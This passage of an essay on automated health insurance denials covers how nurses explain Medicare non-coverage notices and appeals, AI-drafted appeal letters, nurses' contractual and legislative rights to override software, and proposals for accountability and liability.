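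Medical directors face a stricter standard because they make the decision. Under the American Medical Association's *Ethical Obligations of Medical Directors* (2022), a doctor who decides coverage for a health plan must still uphold the core duty to act in patients' best interests and advocate for them. Signing refusals without reading them is hard to reconcile with that duty.

### A conversation on Monday afternoon

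Before going in, the nurse checks the dates on the form and asks the therapist how far the patient walked that morning. She asks whether the daughter can come, and finds a room where they can sit down.

The clinician starts by saying what has happened and who decided it: "Your health plan has decided to stop paying for your stay after Wednesday. The nursing home didn't make that decision." She says who decided because the standard form leaves that unclear.

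Then she should say what she doesn't know. "The plan hasn't told us its reasons. It may have used a computer forecast of how long you'd need to be here, but I don't know whether that affected the decision." She should mention the forecast only if she has reason to think the plan used one.

Next she gives her own view and its limits. "This morning you needed two of us to get out of bed, and I don't think you'd be safe at home yet. But I can't tell you whether Medicare's rules cover a longer stay." If she agrees with the insurer that the patient is ready to leave, she should say so, because the family is deciding whether to risk hundreds of dollars a day.

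The clinician explains the appeal last, so that the patient remembers it. "If you want to challenge this, ring this number before noon tomorrow. You don't need to prepare an argument. Once you've rung, the plan has to send you its reasons, and I'll make sure the therapist's notes are up to date. If you stay and lose the appeal, you may have to pay for the days after Wednesday, so let's find out what that would cost. Signing this form means only that you've received it."

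The nurse writes the deadline on a separate piece of paper and asks the daughter to repeat it. If the patient is too confused to understand the notice, the nurse needs to find whoever can legally act for the patient, rather than just collect a signature. She can do all of this without knowing how the software works.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Inventing a reason for the denial is a mistake, even when it is meant kindly. The daughter asks why, and the nurse, wanting to give her an answer, says that her mother has "stopped making progress". That might be true, but it could lead the daughter to argue the wrong point in the appeal. When the real reasons arrive on Tuesday evening and don't match, she may stop trusting the nurse.

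A cancer patient quoted in *Patient Perspectives on Prior Authorization for Cancer Care* said of an insurer's telephone staff, "Everyone I talked to gave me a different explanation." At least some of those explanations must have been wrong or incomplete.

The other mistake is to blame "the computer", as some nurses in Arkansas did. In a Medicare Advantage case this may be false, since the insurer will say a doctor decided and the nurse has no way to check. In Arkansas it was close to the truth, but it still left the patient with nobody to challenge. A nurse there could have said, "The state's Department of Human Services uses a formula to set your hours. I can't see how it works, and I can't change the result. You can appeal to the department." This describes the software just as accurately and also names the organisation that chose to use it.

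### Do the methods for breaking bad news apply?

Bad news is any information that significantly compromises someone's expectations about the future, according to *Healthcare Professionals Describe Difficulties Encountered When Breaking Bad News to Oncology Patients*. A denial of care usually qualifies. The best-known method for delivering such news is SPIKES, which cancer specialists published in 2000. As McCollom and Tsang (2026), in *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES*, describe it, the clinician:

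1. finds a private setting and sits down;
2. asks what the patient already understands (perception);
3. asks how much she wants to know (invitation);
4. gives the information in plain language (knowledge);
5. acknowledges her emotions;
6. agrees a plan and sums up (strategy and summary).

Most of these steps also work for denials. A nurse who asks what the family already understands may discover that they think the home is throwing them out. The third step is a problem, though, because a patient who puts off hearing about a denial until next week, as she could with a prognosis, will miss the deadline.

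SPIKES also assumes that the news is true and that the clinician understands it. A denial, unlike a tumour, can be appealed. A clinician who uses the method to help a patient accept a denial could harm her if she then gives up an appeal she would have won. The plan agreed in the last step should therefore include the option to appeal.

Clinicians trained in SPIKES have improved measurably, and others have adapted the method for emergency departments, dementia diagnoses and video calls. McCollom and Tsang list no adaptation for coverage denials, and no published study seems to test SPIKES on them. A good study would check whether families remember the deadline and who made the decision, as well as whether they thought the nurse was kind.

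The closest evidence is about doctors who limit treatment because of cost. In *Rationing cancer treatment*, clinicians said that patients were often angry when they learned of these limits, and that some patients asked whether they could still trust their doctor. One department had decided that it must still tell patients about drugs the public system wouldn't fund.

Many doctors don't tell patients when cost has limited their treatment. In *Hidden bedside rationing in the Netherlands*, 73% of the doctors surveyed agreed at least partly that a doctor who withholds a treatment as too expensive should explain the cost considerations. Yet among those who had prescribed something cheaper and less effective, only 12% always told the patient, and 24% never did. Some kidney specialists in *In search of common ground* defended silence, saying that limited resources were the doctor's burden and that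 individual patients shouldn't have to deal with them.

That argument is somewhat humane when the patient can't act on the information. It doesn't work for an insurer's denial, because the patient can appeal and may have less than a day to do it.

### Appeals, telephone calls and AI-written letters

Insurers reverse most denials that patients and doctors appeal. Shin, Chino and colleagues (2024), in *Insurance Denials and Patient Treatment in a Large Academic Radiation Oncology Center*, examined 206 cases at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a specialised hospital in New York, and found that insurers eventually reversed most of their denials of radiotherapy. But a successful appeal didn't always repair the harm, and insurers' demands could also lead to delays, a lower dose or less precisely targeted radiation.

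A small practice might do worse than a large cancer centre, which has a billing department and doctors who know the research. Some clinics appeal routinely. In *Coverage for evidence-based cancer survivorship care services*, most of the staff interviewed said they had a process for automatically appealing denials of evidence-based care. They also said that denials added to patients' stress and contributed to staff burnout.

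Those staff often had to make peer-to-peer calls, in which the treating doctor argues the case with a doctor who works for the insurer. A call can settle a misunderstanding quickly, and it gives the treating doctor someone to question. But it takes the doctor away from patients, often to repeat what is already in the file.

A doctor who makes 40 prior authorization requests a week, the American average, would get about three denials at the 2024 Medicare Advantage rate. If each appeal took an hour and four in five succeeded, appealing every denial would add about three hours a week to the 13 that doctors and their staff already spend on authorization. Each reversal would take an average of 75 minutes. The success rate would probably fall if doctors appealed everything, since they now choose which denials to appeal.

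A doctor can't appeal every denial without neglecting other patients, so it is reasonable to focus on cases where the denial would do the most harm and the evidence for the care is strong. An hour spent on an appeal is easier to justify for cancer treatment than for a cheap test. If she decides not to appeal a denial, she should tell the patient, so that the patient can appeal it.

In a nursing home, the clinician's part of a fast appeal can be much shorter, because the patient starts it by telephone. The reviewer most needs an accurate, specific record. A note that the patient "walked 5 metres with a walker and two people helping, and could not get off the toilet alone" gives the reviewer something to compare with Medicare's criteria, whereas "making slow but steady progress" could describe someone nearly ready to leave. The notes must be true, and a therapist who exaggerates to win one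 appeal will make reviewers doubt the next.

AI can do some of the writing. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) presents it as a way for patients to fight back against insurers that use AI themselves. A language model can turn a chart and a denial letter into a well-organised appeal in minutes. This should help most with prior authorization and employer plans, where the case often depends on written evidence. It helps less with a fast appeal that begins with a telephone call.

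The doctor who signs an AI-written appeal is vouching for it, so somebody still has to check it. It might contain a false claim that the patient has tried a drug, or cite a study that doesn't support the treatment. A doctor who signs 50 of these appeals without reading them has much the same problem as a medical director who signs 50 denials without reading them. The time saved is the drafting time minus the time needed for careful checking, and the doctor may still have to make the call. If easier drafting leads to many more appeals, insurers may also automate their replies.

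### Refusing to deliver the decision

The American Nurses Association recognises a nurse's right to refuse on grounds of conscience, and mentions "economically driven care" as one area where personal and professional values may conflict. The refusal can't rest on convenience or preference. The nurse must give notice early enough for someone else to take over and, according to the association's code, may still face formal or informal consequences.

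Refusing to deliver a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage could get the patient some extra covered days, because the insurer can't stop paying until she has received a valid one. But the extra coverage would last only until a colleague delivered the form, and the nursing home would have failed in its own legal duty. Secretly delaying the notice or leaving out a required detail is much harder to defend than openly refusing, because the nurse would also be deceiving her employer and might leave the family with no time to plan.

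It is usually better to refuse only the part of the task that is wrong. The naviHealth coordinator who wouldn't ask patients why they had appealed did this. A nurse can deliver the notice and still refuse to give a reason she doesn't believe, to discourage an appeal, or to record that a patient is safe to go home when the patient isn't. These refusals protect the patient directly, and a colleague who takes over the notice doesn't undo them.

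The nursing code allows nurses to resign after repeated efforts to change things have failed. It warns that nurses who stay in an ethically compromised organisation, even if they stay because they need the money, risk becoming complicit. That seems too harsh on a nurse whose own employer treats patients honestly and merely has to pass on an insurer's notices. If she moved to another nursing home, she could have to deliver the same form there.

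The code also points to collective action, including bargaining and strikes. A whole staff can refuse more effectively than one nurse, because managers can't hand the form to the next person on the shift. Staff could start by jointly refusing to discourage appeals, or by insisting on enough time to explain each notice. Refusing to deliver any notices would be riskier for patients, since the home might lose its contract with the insurer, which would leave members of that plan with one fewer place to recover.

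## How can responsibility be returned to those who decide?

Even a nurse who handles the conversation well can't tell the family why the plan chose Wednesday or change the date. The plan could fix much of this, or a regulator could require it to.

| Change | What it would fix | Closest existing example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give patients a decision owner they can reach | Families can only question staff who have no power | California patients who get AI-written clinical messages must be told how to reach a human | Staff to answer the calls |
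| Send reasons with the decision | Patients have to appeal before they learn the grounds | US employer health plans | Writing explanations that many patients won't need |
| Let front-line staff override or pause a result | People who spot a mistake can't stop it | Nurses at one New York hospital system can override AI in patient care | Extra days of care, and less consistency |
| Stop judging staff by how closely they match a tool's predictions | A forecast becomes a quota | A bill in the US Senate would restrict this | Losing a cheap check on staff who approve too much |
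| Record overrides and reversals, and make someone act on them | The same mistakes recur | Medicare made one WISeR company submit a plan to correct its performance | Collecting the data, which managers could use against staff |

No published trial seems to have tested any of these changes on coverage denials. The evidence for them is mainly what has gone wrong without them. They could also reduce what payers gain from automation.

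### Why payers automate

Speed is the most obvious gain from automatic approval. Medicare Advantage insurers approved about 48.7 million prior authorization requests in full in 2024. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the approvals alone would take about 8 million hours a year. Software that instantly approved half of them would save about 4 million hours, and patients could start treatment sooner.

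Software can also be more consistent. A formula gives two people with the same answers the same result, and no assessor can use it to favour a neighbour. Australian officials had good reason to worry about how much home care approvals varied from place to place. An agency can correct a formula once for everybody, which is much faster than retraining thousands of assessors.

Every payer has to limit spending. If a plan pays for a third week in a nursing home for people who no longer need it, taxpayers and other members bear the cost. Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* cites a 2023 economic analysis estimating that wider use of AI could cut US health spending by 5 to 10% a year without making care worse. That estimate covers AI throughout health care, so it doesn't show what automated denials save.

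A payer could keep most of the speed gain by letting software approve requests and reserving the slower, more expensive process for refusals, which are a small share of requests. WISeR is supposed to work this way, but its long delays show that the slower process also needs enough staff.

### A decision owner the patient can telephone

Judith Sullivan's notice mentioned a medical director but didn't name them, and Holly Hennessy made about 100 calls about her mother's case. A better notice would include a direct number for someone at the plan who has the patient's file and can change the decision that day.

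California already has a similar rule for clinics and hospitals. When they use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, they must tell the patients how to contact a human, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026). The rule doesn't cover insurers' denials.

The telephone line would probably be cheap. Medicare Advantage members filed 322,379 fast appeals in 2023. If three times as many people called and each call took 20 minutes, plans would need about 160 full-time staff nationwide. Some calls would prevent appeals, because the person answering could correct an obvious mistake at once.

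Naming one person as responsible for a denial could create a new scapegoat. If the notice names only the medical director who signed it, families may blame her for a target her managers set. A health plan could also appoint a "head of responsible AI" who writes reports and takes the blame but can't change anything. To prevent this, a regulator could require the plan to register the name of an executive who can withdraw the tool, change the criteria and abolish the targets. Patients would also need a telephone number to call.

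Insurers have a good reason not to print individual reviewers' names on millions of forms. After a gunman killed UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in New York in December 2024, they can reasonably worry about their reviewers' safety. A job title, a case number and a phone line that someone answers would give the patient most of the benefit of a name.

### Reasons first, and a pause to correct them

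Sending the reasons with the notice is feasible, since employer plans already have to do it. Writing 10 million explanations a year at ten minutes each would take Medicare Advantage plans about 1.7 million hours. They could avoid much of this work by writing explanations only when the treating team disagrees with the end date. The nursing home could note any disagreement when it sends its records.

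A nurse who knew the reasons could catch a mistake such as recording 5 metres as 50, but coverage would still end on Wednesday unless someone at the plan acted in time. To prevent this, when the plan's facts contradict the chart, the nursing home could postpone the end of coverage by two days while an independent reviewer compares them.

Each two-day pause would cost the plan $830 at $415 a day, the price of a shared room in Patricia Maynard's nursing home. Nursing homes earn more the longer patients stay, so some would pause too often. To discourage this, if the reviewer found no real contradiction, the plan could refuse to pay for the extra days and the home could be barred from billing the patient for them. Giving nursing home staff a full override would be harder to justify, because their employer would profit each time they used it.

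### What nurses have won in their contracts

Nurses' unions have negotiated some power over AI in hospitals. In February 2026, after striking for nearly a month, about 10,500 nurses at two New York hospital systems, Montefiore and Mount Sinai, ratified new contracts, according to their union, NYSNA. Armstrong & Getty's *Nurses Say They Have A Tentative Deal To End Nearly Month-Long Strike* (2026) reports that Montefiore's nurses can use their clinical judgment to override AI-generated decisions about patient care. Mount Sinai agreed only to notify the union before it introduces technology that affects nursing. Later that month, nurses at a third system, NewYork-Presbyterian, ratified a contract that also has safeguards on AI, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

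Other contracts give nurses a say before a hospital starts using a tool. National Nurses United says the University of California's contract, which covers 25,000 nurses and runs until January 2030, guarantees them a central role in selecting, designing and validating new technology. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* reports that, according to the union, Mission Hospital in North Carolina agreed in 2024 not to use AI without union approval.

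These contracts bind the hospital, not the patient's insurer. A nurse at Montefiore can reject her hospital's estimate of how ill a patient is, but not UnitedHealthcare's decision to stop paying. Staff need an agreement with the organization that makes the decision, and they can get one only if they work for that organization.

Kaiser Permanente is unusual because it both insures and treats its 12.9 million members. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes Kaiser's 2025 agreement with a group of unions representing about 62,000 of its workers. A task force of five union and five management members will discuss concerns about AI and make recommendations. More than 3,500 existing teams of front-line workers and managers can also suggest uses for AI. Kaiser and the unions agreed that AI should "complement clinical judgment".

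The hardest argument was about when to involve workers. The unions wanted a role from the moment managers define the problem a tool is meant to solve. Managers worried about confidentiality and pointed out that people throughout Kaiser make decisions about technology. The unions were right to care about this early stage, because that is when an organisation decides whether to use a forecast to plan discharges or to end payment. Kochan and colleagues observed the negotiations but not the results, so there is no evidence yet that the agreement has changed any coverage decision.

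### Bills to protect staff who disagree with software

A right to override is of little use to a nurse who expects her manager to punish her for using it. Liz Ortega, a California legislator, told Capitol Weekly that health workers face a "double bind" because they may be blamed if they follow a wrong result and risk retaliation if they override it. Her bill, AB 2575, would have stopped employers from retaliating against workers in direct patient care solely because they overrode or relied on a system.

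Hospitals, doctors' groups and health plans opposed the bill, arguing in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that workers could ignore potentially life-saving information without supervision, and that hospitals would face liability if they disciplined someone whose override had harmed a patient. They also objected to the cost of disclosing details of every system, although LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) indicates that legislators had dropped the disclosure section by late August.

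The objection about discipline was only partly right. The June text kept a worker's duty to meet the standard of care, so a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse who dismissed a sepsis alert without checking the patient. But the nurse might have argued that the hospital was really punishing the override, and the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to decide who was right.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026 for roughly that reason. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the commissioner lacks the expertise to rule on clinical standards. The same day he signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when software informs care. California clinicians therefore have general legal protection for their judgment, but not the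 protection against retaliation that Ortega proposed. A future bill could meet Newsom's objection by sending the clinical question to a panel of clinicians.

AB 2575, which Newsom did not sign, would have done little about insurers' denials because it covered workers who provide direct care. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* would also apply to health plans and the staff who make coverage decisions for them. It would prohibit discipline, lost pay or a bad performance review for a proper override. Employers could face civil penalties of up to $76,987 per violation, and staff could sue.

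Senator Edward Markey introduced the Right to Override Act in October 2025, according to LegisTrack's *Right to Override Act* (2025). ModernAction's *Right to Override Act* lists the bill as still in committee, with no vote scheduled. Under the bill, a naviHealth coordinator could approve more days than nH Predict had forecast without fear of a bad review. The nurse at the nursing home would gain much less, because the bill requires employers to respect their own staff's judgment and the insurer doesn't employ her.

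Some laws about nurses and AI don't address who is responsible for decisions. Washington State, for example, now allows only licensed humans to call themselves nurses (Nodell, 2026, *Sorry AI, you can't call yourself a nurse*). This prevents a chatbot from posing as a nurse but doesn't give human nurses any power over the organization that uses the chatbot.

### Targets and override records

A payer can undo staff's right to override by measuring how often they use it. NaviHealth's 1% target had much the same effect. A plan that wants to stop coordinators from approving too much could instead have a second clinician review a random sample of both their approvals and their referrals, without seeing the forecast. This costs more than comparing two numbers, but it checks whether the coordinator was right.

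The Right to Override Act would also make such targets harder to run. Employers would have to prohibit the sharing of data on how often an identifiable professional departs from a tool's output. The bill doesn't specify whether "sharing" includes passing the data to the professional's own manager, which would matter a great deal for these targets. It makes an exception for malpractice cases, so a patient's lawyer could still find out that a clinician had overridden the software.

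Records of overrides are useful when they are used to evaluate the tool. If coordinators gave more days than the forecast in 40% of cases where the patient lived alone, but in only 5% of other cases, the forecast is probably too short for people who live alone. A low override rate is harder to interpret, since it could mean that the tool is accurate or that staff are afraid to disagree.

Somebody also has to act on the records. The Senate bill would require a committee with at least as many ordinary staff as managers to meet every quarter and report problems. The employer would have to review the committee's findings but wouldn't have to change anything. A stronger rule would set a threshold in advance for requiring changes. For example, a plan might have to stop using a forecast for a group of patients if independent reviewers reversed more than a fifth of the appealed decisions to end their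 coverage.

Habli and colleagues argue for something similar in clinical AI. Developers of safety-critical systems often write a "safety case", an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Habli and colleagues want developers to keep updating it with data from real patients, because nobody can foresee every problem at the design stage. For a coverage tool, this would include finding out what happened to patients after payment stopped, which insurers seldom need to know now.

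### Software that gives no verdict

Lawton and colleagues propose changing what the software produces. Habli and colleagues point out that when software makes a recommendation, it adds little if the doctor works out her own answer first, and if she doesn't, she is accepting its advice blindly.

In Lawton and colleagues' main alternative, the software provides information instead of a recommendation. For a patient with diabetes, it might predict his blood test results and his risk of a heart attack with and without insulin, or highlight the parts of his record that matter most. He and his doctor would then discuss the options, including how he feels about injections, and decide together. In a more advanced version, the software would join the conversation and answer the patient's questions. Lawton and colleagues argue that a doctor can more fairly accept liability for a decision that she understood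 and controlled.

This proposal is untested. Smith and colleagues point out that a probability can be just as opaque as a recommendation. If the software estimates the risk of a heart attack at 30% without insulin and 10% with it, few doctors would feel free to ignore the numbers, even without a recommendation. Highlighting evidence may not help much either, since heat maps did little to protect clinicians from faulty models in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

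The proposal suits clinical advice better than payment decisions. A patient and his doctor usually want the same thing, and the right treatment depends partly on the patient's preferences. But the patient's interests often conflict with the insurer's. However well they discuss the case, the insurer eventually has to pay or refuse, and it should treat people with the same needs alike, regardless of their preferences.

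nH Predict also shows how little the absence of a verdict can achieve, since a manager can turn a prediction into a verdict by telling staff to match it.

Software could still improve coverage reviews by putting the therapist's latest notes on walking, dressing and getting out of bed on one page beside Medicare's criteria, without showing the medical director any predicted date. She would still have to decide, but would start from evidence about this patient. The plan could send the patient the same page as the reasons for its decision.

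### Sharing the cost of harm

Smith and colleagues argue that software developers should owe patients a duty of care, as clinicians do. Developers choose to build systems that influence treatment, and they can foresee that a bad recommendation may hurt someone. If they fail to take proper care, they should share responsibility for the harm. A developer that only sells forecasts could reply that the insurer misused them, but that defense would be weak if the developer had marketed the forecasts as a way to cut spending on care.

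AB 2575 would have made a narrower change. Developers and hospitals sometimes have an incentive to argue that a clinician's failure to override the software was a "superseding cause", one that broke the link between their own conduct and the injury. If that argument succeeds, they owe nothing. The bill would have prohibited the argument while still letting a jury assign the clinician a share of the fault, such as 30%. This is close to a legal ban on moral crumple zones. According to Nonalgorithmic, Newsom's veto message didn't discuss this provision, so his objection to the rest of the bill is not a reason to avoid proposing it again.

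Smith and Fotheringham propose that developers and clinicians pay into a common insurance scheme for harm that involves AI. Lawton and colleagues note that a clinician in England who is found liable can already try to recover some of the money from the developer, but she has to prove that the developer was liable too, and the developer's contract may exclude such claims. The common scheme would avoid that second lawsuit.

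Premiums would have to reflect risk, or careful developers would subsidise careless ones. Suppose payers joined the pool as well, and one in every 200 patients whose coverage ended suffered an injury that cost $60,000. A plan would owe the pool $300 for each patient whose coverage it ended. If better reviews halved the injuries, it would owe $150, which would give it a reason to pay for them.

But US payers have little reason to join the pool. Federal law already blocks most injury claims against employer plans and Medicare Advantage insurers, so they would be paying to insure a risk they mostly don't have. Without payers, the pool would spread the cost between clinicians and developers and leave out the organisation that saves money when it refuses care. States probably couldn't force these payers to contribute, so Congress would have to.

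### Inconsistency, favouritism and spending

The best objection to overrides is that they bring back the unfairness formulas were meant to remove. Families who argue well may get more, and an assessor may be more generous to people who remind her of her own parents. She will also make honest mistakes. Suppose a formula gives 50 people in 1,000 too little care. Assessors who can override it might correct 40 of those results but also raise 60 that were already right. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to leave someone without enough help than to pay for help someone doesn't need.

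An agency can limit the damage from overrides without banning them. It could allow them only for a specific reason that the formula doesn't score, such as a carer's upcoming hospital stay, and require a second clinician to agree. It could also publish override rates by region, and if one region overrides 3% of results and another 30%, it can investigate the difference. If staff override only 3% of results overall, the other 97% of people still get the formula's result, which is far more consistent than leaving every case to an assessor's judgment.

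Payers may also object that these changes would make it impossible to control spending. They would raise administrative costs, which members and taxpayers would eventually pay, but they wouldn't require payers to cover anything new. A state that can't afford its home care programme could still reduce everyone's hours, as long as it did so openly and accepted the political consequences. Medicare Advantage plans have less freedom because they generally have to follow Medicare's coverage criteria, but they could still stop paying when a patient no longer meets those criteria. If a plan's savings disappeared once it had to give its reasons and answer the telephone, many of those savings had probably come from denials it couldn't justify or from patients who gave up.
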